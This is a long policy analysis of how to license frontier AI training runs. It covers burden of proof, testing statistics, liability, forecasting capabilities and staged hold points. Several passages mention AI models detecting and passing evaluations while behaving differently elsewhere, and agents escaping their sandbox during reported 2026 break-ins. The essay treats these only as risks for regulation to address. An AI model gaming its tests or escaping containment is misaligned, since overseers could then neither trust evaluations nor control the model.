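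Some proposals state that unresolved doubt should count against the developer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of large runs, later submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and eventually need approval. If regulators cannot be assured that the risks are low enough, the run should not go ahead. Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) would set a stricter test, but only at release, when the developer would have to prove that its system is safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. A company that showed its model was harmless could still fail this test if it could not show that the public would gain.

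### When a run is worth the risk

A simple model shows why the treatment of doubt matters so much. Suppose a run brings society a benefit B if it goes well, and causes a loss L with probability p. A regulator that wants the best result on average should permit the run when

(1 − p)B > pL

which is the same as

p < B/(B + L)

If the benefit is $10 billion and the loss is $10 trillion, about a third of annual US output, the limit is 10/10,010. The regulator should therefore allow the run only if the chance of disaster is below about one in a thousand.

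Suppose the evidence places p between 0.0001 and 0.01, and nobody can narrow the range. On average, the run gains about $9 billion at the low end and loses about $90 billion at the high end. If the developer carries the burden of persuasion, the regulator must refuse the run, because the developer has not shown that p is below 0.001. If the state carries the burden, the run goes ahead, because the state has not shown that p is above 0.001.

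The standard of proof can matter just as much. Suppose p is either 0.0001 or 0.01, and officials can estimate how likely each value is. Wrongly refusing the safer run costs $9 billion, while wrongly permitting the more dangerous one costs $90 billion. The regulator should therefore permit the run only if it is at least 91% sure that the lower value is correct. Under the ordinary civil standard, a developer would win if the regulator were only 60% sure, and permitting the run would then cost society about $31 billion on average. Under that standard, the burden of persuasion affects the outcome only when the evidence is exactly balanced, so a law that put the burden on developers but required only "more likely than not" might change few decisions.

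Requiring a fixed level of confidence is not enough either, because it ignores how high p could be if the regulator is wrong. A regulator might be 95% sure that p is 0.0001 but think there is a 5% chance that the developer has misunderstood its own system and p is really 0.1. The average is then about 0.005, five times the limit.

Some losses, above all human extinction, are hard to price. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by proposing that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of harm. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security disaster from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock.

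These figures don't specify a time period, and a law would need to. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year allows about ten times as much risk over a decade as a limit of 1 in 100,000 per decade. The units are also easy to get wrong. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes banning AI development above a compute threshold unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety, describes an American nuclear limit as a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risk near a reactor. Wasil and colleagues, discussing a similar nuclear limit, explain that the 0.1% is a share of certain other risks people already face.

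### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a developer tries to meet the limit of 0.001 by testing. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

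To bring the bound down to 0.001, the developer would need about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in those 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.0016, and the developer would then need about 4,700 trials in all, with no more failures. The number also depends heavily on the assumed benefit and loss:

| Benefit if the run goes well | Loss if it goes badly | Highest acceptable p | Clean trials needed |
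|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | 0.0099 | about 300 |
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 0.0010 | about 3,000 |
| $10 billion | $100 trillion | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 0.0099 | about 300 |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 0.091 | about 30 |

A company that can run thousands of copies of a model at once could probably manage three thousand trials. But the rule requires the trials to be independent and the probability of failure to stay constant, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. The trials must also resemble the situations in which a failure would matter. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone who reads "no events" should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

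Tests of AI models seldom meet these conditions. Developers often repeat the same scenarios, so their trials are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the standard correction for clustered data divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 59 independent trials. The bound is then about 0.05, fifty times the limit.

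The probability of failure is unlikely to stay constant either. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that shows no sign of a dangerous ability in one test may show it in a slightly different setting, or after its developer improves the model further. They also warn that advanced models might behave differently during evaluation. A model that detected the test could pass all 3,000 trials, and the regulator would learn little about how it behaves at other times.

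In the decision rule, p also covers the whole run and everything the finished model later does, whereas a test usually covers a single task. If the model will carry out a million tasks, each with the same independent risk, the risk per task must stay below about one in a billion. Showing that by testing alone would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

Developers can need fewer trials if they test for warning signs, such as an escape from a sandbox, because these are much more common than disasters. If every disaster had to begin with an escape, and only one escape in a hundred led to disaster, the developer would need a hundredth as many trials. But it would also need evidence that only one escape in a hundred leads to disaster, which sandbox tests cannot provide.

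A developer applying to start training can offer test results only from earlier models, and these help only if the developer can explain why the new model will behave similarly. Test results can therefore be only one part of a safety case, the structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe.

### The argument for making developers persuade

Bengio and colleagues cite the weakness of testing as a reason to put the burden on developers. Their paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, has 25 authors, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They argue that current tests can easily miss problems and that governments may not acquire the expertise to find them quickly enough. They say developers know their own systems best, so developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Governments would set the limits,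 employ experts to check the developers' arguments, and hold companies liable if their safety claims proved false.

The paper is a position statement. It recommends that governments be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, such as ones that could evade human control, but it does not call for licensing every large run now. Wasil and colleagues go further and would apply the burden of proof to both the development and deployment of high-risk AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also has states set the limits and developers show that they meet them.

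A law can use the language of proof without requiring anyone to persuade an official. An early version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, required a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities" (quoted in *Safety Cases*, 2024), but the developer would have made that determination itself.

Many of these proposals are based on the precautionary principle, which the Future of Life Institute invokes by name. In the principle's mild form, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government can accept this and still have to justify each restriction. The institute's version is stronger because it prohibits an activity until the proponent has shown that the activity is acceptable.

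This stronger version has the practical advantage of giving developers a reason to look for evidence. In the earlier example, the run's risk is either 0.0001 or 0.01. If the two are equally likely, a study that settled which is correct would be worth up to $4.5 billion to society, because it would have a 50% chance of clearing a run worth $9 billion. A developer that could not start without the answer would be willing to pay for the study. If the state carried the burden, the developer could start at once, and the study could only hinder it.

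### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in a draft federal bill that it shared with a few congressional offices. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek an order, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

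The judge would owe the department no deference, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). The judge would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin adds that the department would have to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe.

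The draft places a burden of production on developers. They would have to test their models, publish the findings and submit to periodic review by outside evaluators, who would report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. But the state would carry the burden of persuasion, and if the judge did nothing, the model would stay in use.

Some critics have focused on the size of the harm. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) complains that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. For training runs, though, the word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle than the $1 billion threshold, since the disaster in the worked example is 10,000 times larger. A model that does not yet exist can hardly pose an imminent risk, so a judge could rarely stop a run before it began. Even the 1% chance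 of losing $10 trillion that makes the example run a terrible bet might not count as imminent.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the harm threshold came from California law and might need revising. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but he thought the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He also accepted that the bar could not be so high that the government never used the power when needed.

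Mowshowitz replied that workplace and chemical dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He noted that even in workplace cases, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

Anthropic recently experienced a sudden government halt. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and that access returned on 1 July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, but he thinks narrowing the shutdown power might make sense if one does not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. The company's fear of abuse is reasonable,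 but it is a better argument for fast, independent review of any halt than for a test as demanding as imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) contains two ideas that would move the draft closer to its critics' position. One is a temporary order that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. The model would stay off while the government tried to prove its case, which would change the default outcome but leave the burden of persuasion on the government. The other would let an agency seek a ban on deploying further models when a developer has not completed the required evaluations, or has given its evaluator too little time or access. The government would then have to prove only that evidence was missing, which is far easier than proving that a catastrophe is coming.

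### Proving a negative

Wasil and colleagues want developers to provide evidence that the risk is below a set limit. Under the right conditions, 3,000 trials without a failure provide that kind of evidence. A common complaint about the developer's burden is that nobody can prove a negative. No company can show that its model will never cause a disaster, just as no manufacturer can show that its aircraft will never crash, but the main proposals do not ask for such proof.

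The complaint is more serious when the limit is very low and the conditions do not hold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. It recommends that technical teams make an affirmative safety case to the project's board before passing each of a series of thresholds. It also concedes that it may become possible to train very advanced models before it is possible to make watertight safety cases for them. If so, a strict burden of proof would in effect ban training those models for an unknown period.

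Some supporters would welcome a standard that nobody can yet meet. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops the most dangerous systems, and argues against building autonomous, general AI that is smarter than people. Bengio and colleagues take a more moderate position. They argue that a system is easier to prove safe when its abilities are limited, so the burden would be light for weak models and grow with the danger. That is plausible for models close to existing ones, but proving safety would remain difficult for models that go well beyond them. A legislature that sets a standard nobody can yet meet for such models should recognise that it is choosing a moratorium.

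The evidence would be no better if the state had the burden of proof. Officials would have to prove that a model will be dangerous before it is trained, and they would know less about it than its developer does. If neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden always loses.

### The cost of refusal

Refusing a run can also lead to deaths and prevent discoveries. The model might have helped to find a treatment, and patients who die without that treatment won't know they might have had it. Officials are more likely to be blamed for a disaster they allowed than for a discovery they prevented, so they may lean towards refusal even without a formal burden on the developer. More broadly, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, because inaction carries risks too.

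The decision rule can account for this through B. If a run would bring benefits worth $1 trillion, the limit on p rises from 0.001 to about 0.09. High costs of refusal therefore justify accepting more risk, but they do not show that the state should carry the burden of proof.

B should include only what a refusal would lose. If the developer can return in a year with better evidence, a refusal delays the benefit by a year. If other models could do much of the same work, even less is lost. Aguirre argues that "Tool AI", which avoids combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, could transform medicine and speed up science. This is a forecast, and any benefits that depend on that combination would still be lost or delayed. L should likewise include only the loss that a refusal would avoid, which is smaller if a rival would train an equally dangerous model anyway.

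### Approval beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

A government could also leave training unlicensed and rely on courts to make developers pay for harm. Ball (2025) favours this approach in a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which would strengthen the common law (the rules that judges develop case by case) and create a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations. In an ordinary negligence suit, the victim carries the burden of persuasion.

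The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) uses four factors to work out when each approach is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Ability to pay gives the clearest reason for regulating large training runs. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, starts with a firm that spends x on precautions and has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. If it must pay for all the harm, it will choose the x that minimises

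x + p(x)h

which is also the total cost to society. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If its assets A are smaller than h, it will minimise x + p(x)A instead and spend too little on precautions. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

In the earlier example, a developer worth $500 billion that would keep the whole $10 billion benefit could lose at most $500 billion of the $10 trillion. It would therefore gain on average from any run with p below 10/510, or about 0.02, which is twenty times society's limit. If victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm and winning in court, the developer's limit would rise to about 0.04. Courts can sometimes award more than the harm done to make up for cases in which defendants escape liability, but a larger award makes no difference to a company that cannot pay an award equal to the harm.

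Liability works much better for smaller harms. The same developer could pay in full for $1 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it a good reason to prevent break-ins like those of 2026, if the victims could identify the developer.

Negligence law has another weakness. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much of a risky activity to undertake. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find hard to include in the negligence standard. A court might therefore ask whether a developer trained its model carefully, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. Strict liability would correct this by making the company pay for accidents however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute recommends strict liability for the most advanced systems,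 but it would not help with losses that exceed the company's assets.

Developers usually understand their systems better than an agency does, which favours liability over regulation because an ill-informed regulator may demand the wrong precautions. Making developers produce evidence narrows this gap, but the agency still needs people who can evaluate that evidence. Developers' knowledge also has limits. For example, nobody at OpenAI knew about the flaws through which its agents left their sandbox.

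Liability is also often cheaper to run, because courts become involved only after somebody has suffered harm. This advantage matters less for training licences. Belfield expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, although a low compute threshold would cover many more. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs average a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

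A government can use both liability and regulation. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), neither alone produces the right amount of caution, and using both is generally better. A training licence should therefore leave victims free to sue. In its June framework, Anthropic likewise says that complying with federal rules should not give companies any immunity from state liability law.

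Shavell's analysis supports some control before training, but it does not establish who should carry the burden of persuasion. A regulator could review every plan in advance and still have to prove danger before refusing one. The reason to put the burden on the developer is that it controls most of the evidence and would accept more risk than the public should, since it could pay for only a fraction of the worst loss. A lighter burden would be enough for a developer that could pay for the worst plausible damage from a run.

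## What the developer must show before training starts

A developer applying for a training licence can describe its plans, its data centres and its earlier models, but anything it says about the new model is a forecast, because that model does not exist yet. CAIP's 2024 model legislation has one of the most detailed lists of what an application should contain. For systems of high concern, it would require separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. A training permit would cover one system, and the developer would have to apply again to add features not in the first application.

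Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the bill, lists eight criteria for a training permit. Officials would score each application on these criteria instead of checking it against fixed requirements.

### The contents of an application

A hypothetical developer that wants to train a general-purpose model with strong programming skills would start by stating the *purpose* of the run. CAIP's bill would require this statement even from developers in its medium tier, who would not need a permit. Mowshowitz found the requirement odd. Although a general-purpose model has no single use, its developer can still say where it plans to deploy the model and what it expects users to gain. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the company set out both for each of its frontier models. The regulator also needs to know the purpose to compare the run with less risky plans.

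The developer next states the *maximum computation and the schedule*, asking for up to 3×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. At the speeds and rental prices assumed earlier, the run would take about 117 days and cost about $560 million. *Certified Safe* would also require a timeline for each phase of training. Otherwise a developer could stay within its total but move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which might greatly change the model's abilities.

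For *predicted capabilities*, CAIP's bill calls for the highest level the developer intends to reach and a theory of how abilities will develop on the way. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer would predict test scores, each with a range, at successive checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model). Some of the tests should cover dangerous skills. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the main ones: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The invented developer predicts that its model will solve 20% of a set of 200 hacking exercises after 10^26 FLOP and 35% at the end of the run.

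The developer must then explain why those capabilities are safe by linking the forecast to its safeguards. Suppose it already has a specialised hacking model that solves 50% of the same exercises, and that this model has failed in thousands of attempts to escape the sandbox planned for the new run. Those failures are decent evidence that the sandbox would contain any model scoring up to 50%, and weak evidence for models scoring higher. *Certified Safe* calls the 15 points between the forecast and that 50% limit a safety buffer.

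CAIP's bill deals with *theft of the weights* mainly through the separate weights permit, although the training criteria include a plan for detecting attempts at unauthorised access. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from RAND, on which a company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached that level, so a regulator that required it then would have had to refuse every developer. *Certified Safe* would let data centres obtain certificates in advance for a given level of security, and a developer could train a model only at a site secure enough for the abilities the developer forecasts.

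The criteria also include *containment during training*. The Hugging Face break-in showed that testing the sandbox beforehand is not enough, so a good application would also explain how the developer would detect an escape and who could cut the connection.

In the *plan for surprises*, the developer explains how it will spot abilities that differ from its forecast and how it will respond, up to a full halt. Large developers have already accepted this in principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early company policies, and all three provide for tests during training and set conditions for halting development. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training began, to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down, but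 it would not have required a permit.

Finally, the developer must show who will be told what, and when, both inside the company and in government. If OpenAI's staff had been required to tell a named security officer and the regulator about the agents' internet access on the day they noticed it, the run might have been stopped weeks before the break-in.

### Safety cases before and after training

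Before training, a developer can only promise to test the model. A safety case for a finished model can draw on tests in which testers attack the model, fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities, and count its failures. Even then, the case may have gaps. MIRI (2024), a research institute that studies the loss of human control over AI, wants developers to show that their tests bring out a model's full abilities, that the test tasks measure the dangerous skill, and that the list of dangerous skills is complete.

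A released model may have millions of users, so its safety case has to address misuse by strangers. During training, the main dangers are theft, escape and careless use by the company itself. The safety case for training is therefore narrower, and it only has to hold for some months.

What the developer can offer in advance is a conditional argument: the safeguards are good enough as long as the model's abilities stay below a stated level, and the developer will notice and stop if they go above it. Each part needs its own evidence:

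- The model will probably stay below the level. The developer can compare its forecasts for earlier models with what happened.
- The safeguards work up to that level. Outside specialists can attack them, and the developer can set existing models against them.
- Tests during the run would reveal a model that had gone too far. One team can secretly train a skill into a model and see whether another team's tests find it.
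- The run would actually stop. The company can hold drills.

The chance of a serious accident is then roughly

P(abilities exceed the level) × P(tests miss it) × P(safeguards fail)

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier failures have already happened. If the values are 5%, 10% and 2%, the result is 1 in 10,000. That is ten times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, for widespread loss of control. (Not every accident would be that bad, so the comparison is a harsh one.)

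The second and third figures are easy to underestimate, because a model that turns out much more capable than its developer expected may also be better at recognising tests and getting round safeguards. If the tests then miss the problem half the time and the safeguards fail 20% of the time, the chance of an accident rises to 1 in 200. The developer would have to measure both figures on weaker models, so it could underestimate the chance of an accident by a factor of fifty. Good forecasts matter a great deal because they reduce the first figure and make this problem less likely to arise.

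### How well loss can be predicted

Researchers predict loss by training several small models and extending the trend. They call such a trend a scaling law. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, uses the form

L = 1.5 + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computation, and the researchers choose A and α to fit the small runs. Suppose runs of 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP end with losses of 2.50 and 2.30. The part above 1.5 has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.8, so every tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by 0.8. At 10^26 FLOP it should be 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and the forecast loss is 1.91.

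*Meta Models* (2026) tested forecasts of this kind on Marin's largest run while the run was still in progress. It fixed its prediction on 25 August 2026, using 77 checkpoints from four smaller runs and five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large one. The large run crashed in September after passing 14% of its planned length. All 14 measurements taken after the forecast fell inside its 90% range, and the average error was 0.0216.

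A licence applicant would have to forecast the large run without any data from it. Using only the small runs, Marin's own scaling law had an average error of 0.0576 and the new method had an error of 0.0788. An applicant's errors would therefore have been around three times as large as those of a forecaster who had seen the first few per cent of training. The forecast for the end of the run was also imprecise. It put the final loss at 2.03, with a range from 1.85 to 2.46, which includes the loss of 2.25 that the model had already reached when training stopped.

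### How poorly loss predicts particular skills

A regulator cares about loss mainly for what it implies about skills, and this connection is much weaker. In the best case, a simple formula links the two:

test score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

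Small changes in method also mattered. On one reading test, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text the researchers used to measure loss. Two projects shared ten tasks, including a test of common-sense questions on which scores showed a clean upward trend in one project but rose and fell in the other. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 39% figure comes from only one of these projects, so it may not carry over to frontier models. Lourie and colleagues also think better techniques could make such forecasts more reliable.

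Predictions have improved somewhat since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional curve. But the network relies partly on scores the model has already achieved during training, which an applicant would not have before training starts. The average can also hide a large error on an important task, such as hacking. A miss of 60 points on one task and about 1 point on each of the others would still average about 2 points.

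AI models are not yet much help as forecasters. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well several of them could predict changes in scores within individual runs. Across eight collections of runs, none did better than simply assuming that the latest score would not change. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol full information about a run, instead of only the curve of past scores, increased its errors by 27%. Where scores had levelled off, the models tended to predict gains that did not occur.

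Outsiders can't easily check a developer's theory against public records either. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found no published estimate of training computation for 19 of 27 closed models, including all those from 2026. Only seven systems had both a computation estimate and a result on a widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete. A regulator would therefore need the power to demand a developer's private forecasts for earlier models and the results.

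MIRI warned in 2024 that developers had no principled way to predict capabilities, so a run could produce a model too capable for the security measures in place. The later work weakens that claim for loss, but the claim still largely holds for particular skills. That work also deals mostly with pretraining and ordinary benchmarks, whereas reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities without changing its loss, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 showed.

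Developers can better predict what a model can do once they have a checkpoint to test. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of the known scores of 84 models and estimated them from the other half, with a typical error of 7.6%. A developer could run a modest set of tests on a checkpoint and learn a good deal about how it would do on the rest, although a new and dangerous skill might not follow the usual pattern.

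### Hold points

Since forecasts get better as a run proceeds, it makes sense for the regulator to grant permission in stages, with hold points between them. The regulator then has to trust each forecast only as far as the next hold point.

*Certified Safe* describes a flexible hold point. The developer tests checkpoints throughout the run and revises its forecast when a result falls outside the stated range. If the new forecast is much higher, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. A board of officials and independent experts may pause the run in extreme cases, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training. The board may also pause the run if the developer would probably not have received permission to start with the revised forecast. But training continues unless the board acts, so a slow or timid board would let the run go on after a surprising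 result. A strict hold point stops the run until the developer has justified continuing.

Suppose the invented developer receives a licence for 3×10^26 FLOP with strict hold points at 10^26 and 2×10^26. It reaches the first on day 39 and reports these results:

| Test at 10^26 FLOP | Forecast | Accepted range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.91 | 1.88–1.94 | 1.90 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 30% | 22–38% | 33% |
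| Hacking exercises | 20% | 12–28% | 41% |

The loss is almost exactly as predicted and shows no sign of a problem, but the hacking score is 13 points above the top of its predicted range. On a test of 200 exercises, chance could account for about 7 points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

The developer now has to redo its forecast for the end of the run. It had expected the score to rise from 20% to 35%, which would slightly more than double the odds of solving an exercise, from 0.25 to 0.54. If the odds rise by the same factor from the new starting point, the final score will be about 60%. The evidence about the sandbox covered only models that score up to 50%, so the safety case no longer supports the rest of the run, even though the current checkpoint is still within the range that evidence covered.

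The developer could show that the exercises had leaked into the training data and that the model does much worse on new ones. It could build a stronger sandbox, test it against a more capable model and ask for an amended licence. Or it could keep the checkpoint and end the run. Training does not resume unless the developer persuades the regulator, because the developer carries the burden of persuasion.

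Stopping a training run that uses 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip per hour, so a two-week stop would add about 12% to the cost of the run. The loss would be smaller if the company used the chips for other work.

False alarms could make this expensive. Suppose the developer forecasts 20 scores, and each has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its forecast range by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at each hold point is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. A sensible rule would require a quick second test with new exercises, and a long stop only if the high score recurs. It could also exclude unexpectedly high scores in harmless skills.

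Developers would have reasons to distort their forecasts, since a very wide range, for example, would almost never trigger a stop. *Certified Safe* counters this by tying safeguards to the forecast. A developer that predicts a highly capable model has to pay for strong security from the start, while one that underestimates the model's abilities risks a pause. The paper would still accept wide ranges for unusually novel models, where honest uncertainty is greatest. In those cases, the regulator should put the hold points closer together.

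The spacing between hold points should depend on computation rather than time. CAIP's bill has a rule for its medium tier that works much like a hold point. Developers must test every month, and must report and stop training if the model scores 80% on any of several listed benchmarks. But a cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the tier's threshold of 10^24 FLOP within ten hours and perform about 7.7×10^25 FLOP, 77 times the threshold, before the first monthly test. *Certified Safe* suggests running lightweight tests very often and the full set less often, which would catch most sudden jumps without stopping the run each time.

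The tests must also bring out what a checkpoint can do. A model fresh from pretraining may score low only because it is bad at following instructions, so *Certified Safe* would have developers fine-tune a copy before testing it. The containment plan has to cover the hold points as well as the training between them, because the break-ins of 2026 mostly happened during tests of hacking skills.

Hardware could enforce the stops. Aguirre describes chips that perform only a licensed amount of training and then wait for a new permission signal. If each licensed amount were small, the regulator could halt a run by withholding the signal, without relying on the company's staff to obey. This would require changes to chips or their software, and the regulator would have to guard the signalling system, since anyone who controlled it could shut down a competitor.

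### How the staged schemes differ

| Scheme | Before training | During training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP's 2024 bill | Permit, with a scored application | The developer's own plan for surprises | Separate permit |
| Belfield | Notification at first, later a safety case, finally approval | Independent evaluations and reports on data centre use | Possible approval based on independent tests |
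| *Certified Safe* | Approval of plans, forecasts and safeguards | Tests against the forecast, with possible pauses | Experiments to meet agreed requirements |
| Aguirre | Nothing, registration, approval or prohibition, depending on the tier | Chips that may need repeated permission | Safety case and audits for the higher tiers |

Belfield's scheme would be the easiest to start with because it builds on duties to notify. The developer's safety case would contain evidence of expected capabilities, security details and a testing plan. Outside risk assessors could comment on it before approval became compulsory, which would give both sides some practice. In the early phases, however, a regulator could read an alarming safety case and have no power to stop the run.

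Aguirre sorts models by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer must register a planned model that is strong in two of these. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety and security plan before training. Any such model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train, or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, is prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit. The largest known training run is already at half the training limit.

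These tiers are hard to apply before training because they describe the finished model. A developer has to forecast its model's autonomy and intelligence to know whether it needs approval, and an optimistic company could place itself in the lower tier. Aguirre is also somewhat inconsistent about timing. In his main text, he calls for quantitative guarantees of safety before the most capable systems are developed, but his table of tiers requires only an approved plan at that stage and leaves the safety case until deployment. The table is more realistic, given how weak forecasts are. *Certified Safe* handles this problem best because it assumes that some forecasts will be wrong and sets out what happens when they are.

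CAIP itself moved towards control at release. Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a new version, the Responsible AI Act, which exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a developer's safeguards were adequate before it could receive a deployment permit. The announcement does not mention a training permit. Green-Lowe, the group's director, describes the new version as friendlier to Republicans, with more reliance on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. In his account, the government office could block a model's deployment if it found the audit unsatisfactory. The new version may well be easier to pass and to run, since auditors would have a finished model to test. But a deployment permit would not have covered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

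### Scores, fixed rules and discretion

Mowshowitz liked most of the 2024 bill's criteria but not the scoring. A company might spend heavily on chips and staff, collect as many points as it could, and still not know what would decide its application. He wanted many of the criteria to become clear rules that every applicant has to meet.

Scoring also lets an application's strengths make up for weaknesses that should be decisive. Suppose officials award up to ten points for each of the eight criteria and the pass mark is 60. An application with nine points on seven criteria gets 63 and passes, even if it scores zero for containment. A minimum score on each criterion would fix this.

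The bill also lets officials consider an applicant's resources, reputation and record of predicting AI capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that a company could therefore follow every rule and still be refused a permit. An administration could use that discretion to punish a company it disliked or to protect established firms. The prediction record is reasonable to consider, given how hard prediction is, but a newcomer doesn't have one.

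Developers in the United States already face some of this uncertainty without a licensing law. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". According to the Center for American Progress, the administration had by then reportedly completed a voluntary framework for such models but declined to publish it.

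Mowshowitz also makes a strong case for discretion. Companies can find ways around almost any technical rule. If officials may not consider whether an applicant is acting in good faith, the rules have to be strict enough to restrain the least responsible company, and every other company has to follow them too. Nobody knows yet what the right requirements are, so an agency must also be able to change them quickly. Mowshowitz concludes that the agency should have broad powers, but with more guidance from Congress than the bill gives.

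The evidence on forecasting suggests which requirements can be fixed and which need judgement. Officials can already check a computation limit, a security level, a shutdown drill and a reporting plan, so these can be fixed. They will have to use judgement on the forecast and the safety argument, because the reasons for believing them will differ from one model to the next. Officials can give written reasons for these decisions, which would help later applicants see what is enough.

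Some secrecy may be necessary, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* proposes that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep the detailed tests classified. Similarly, for each hold point, a licensing agency could publish the skill being tested and the score that would stop a run, but not the test questions.

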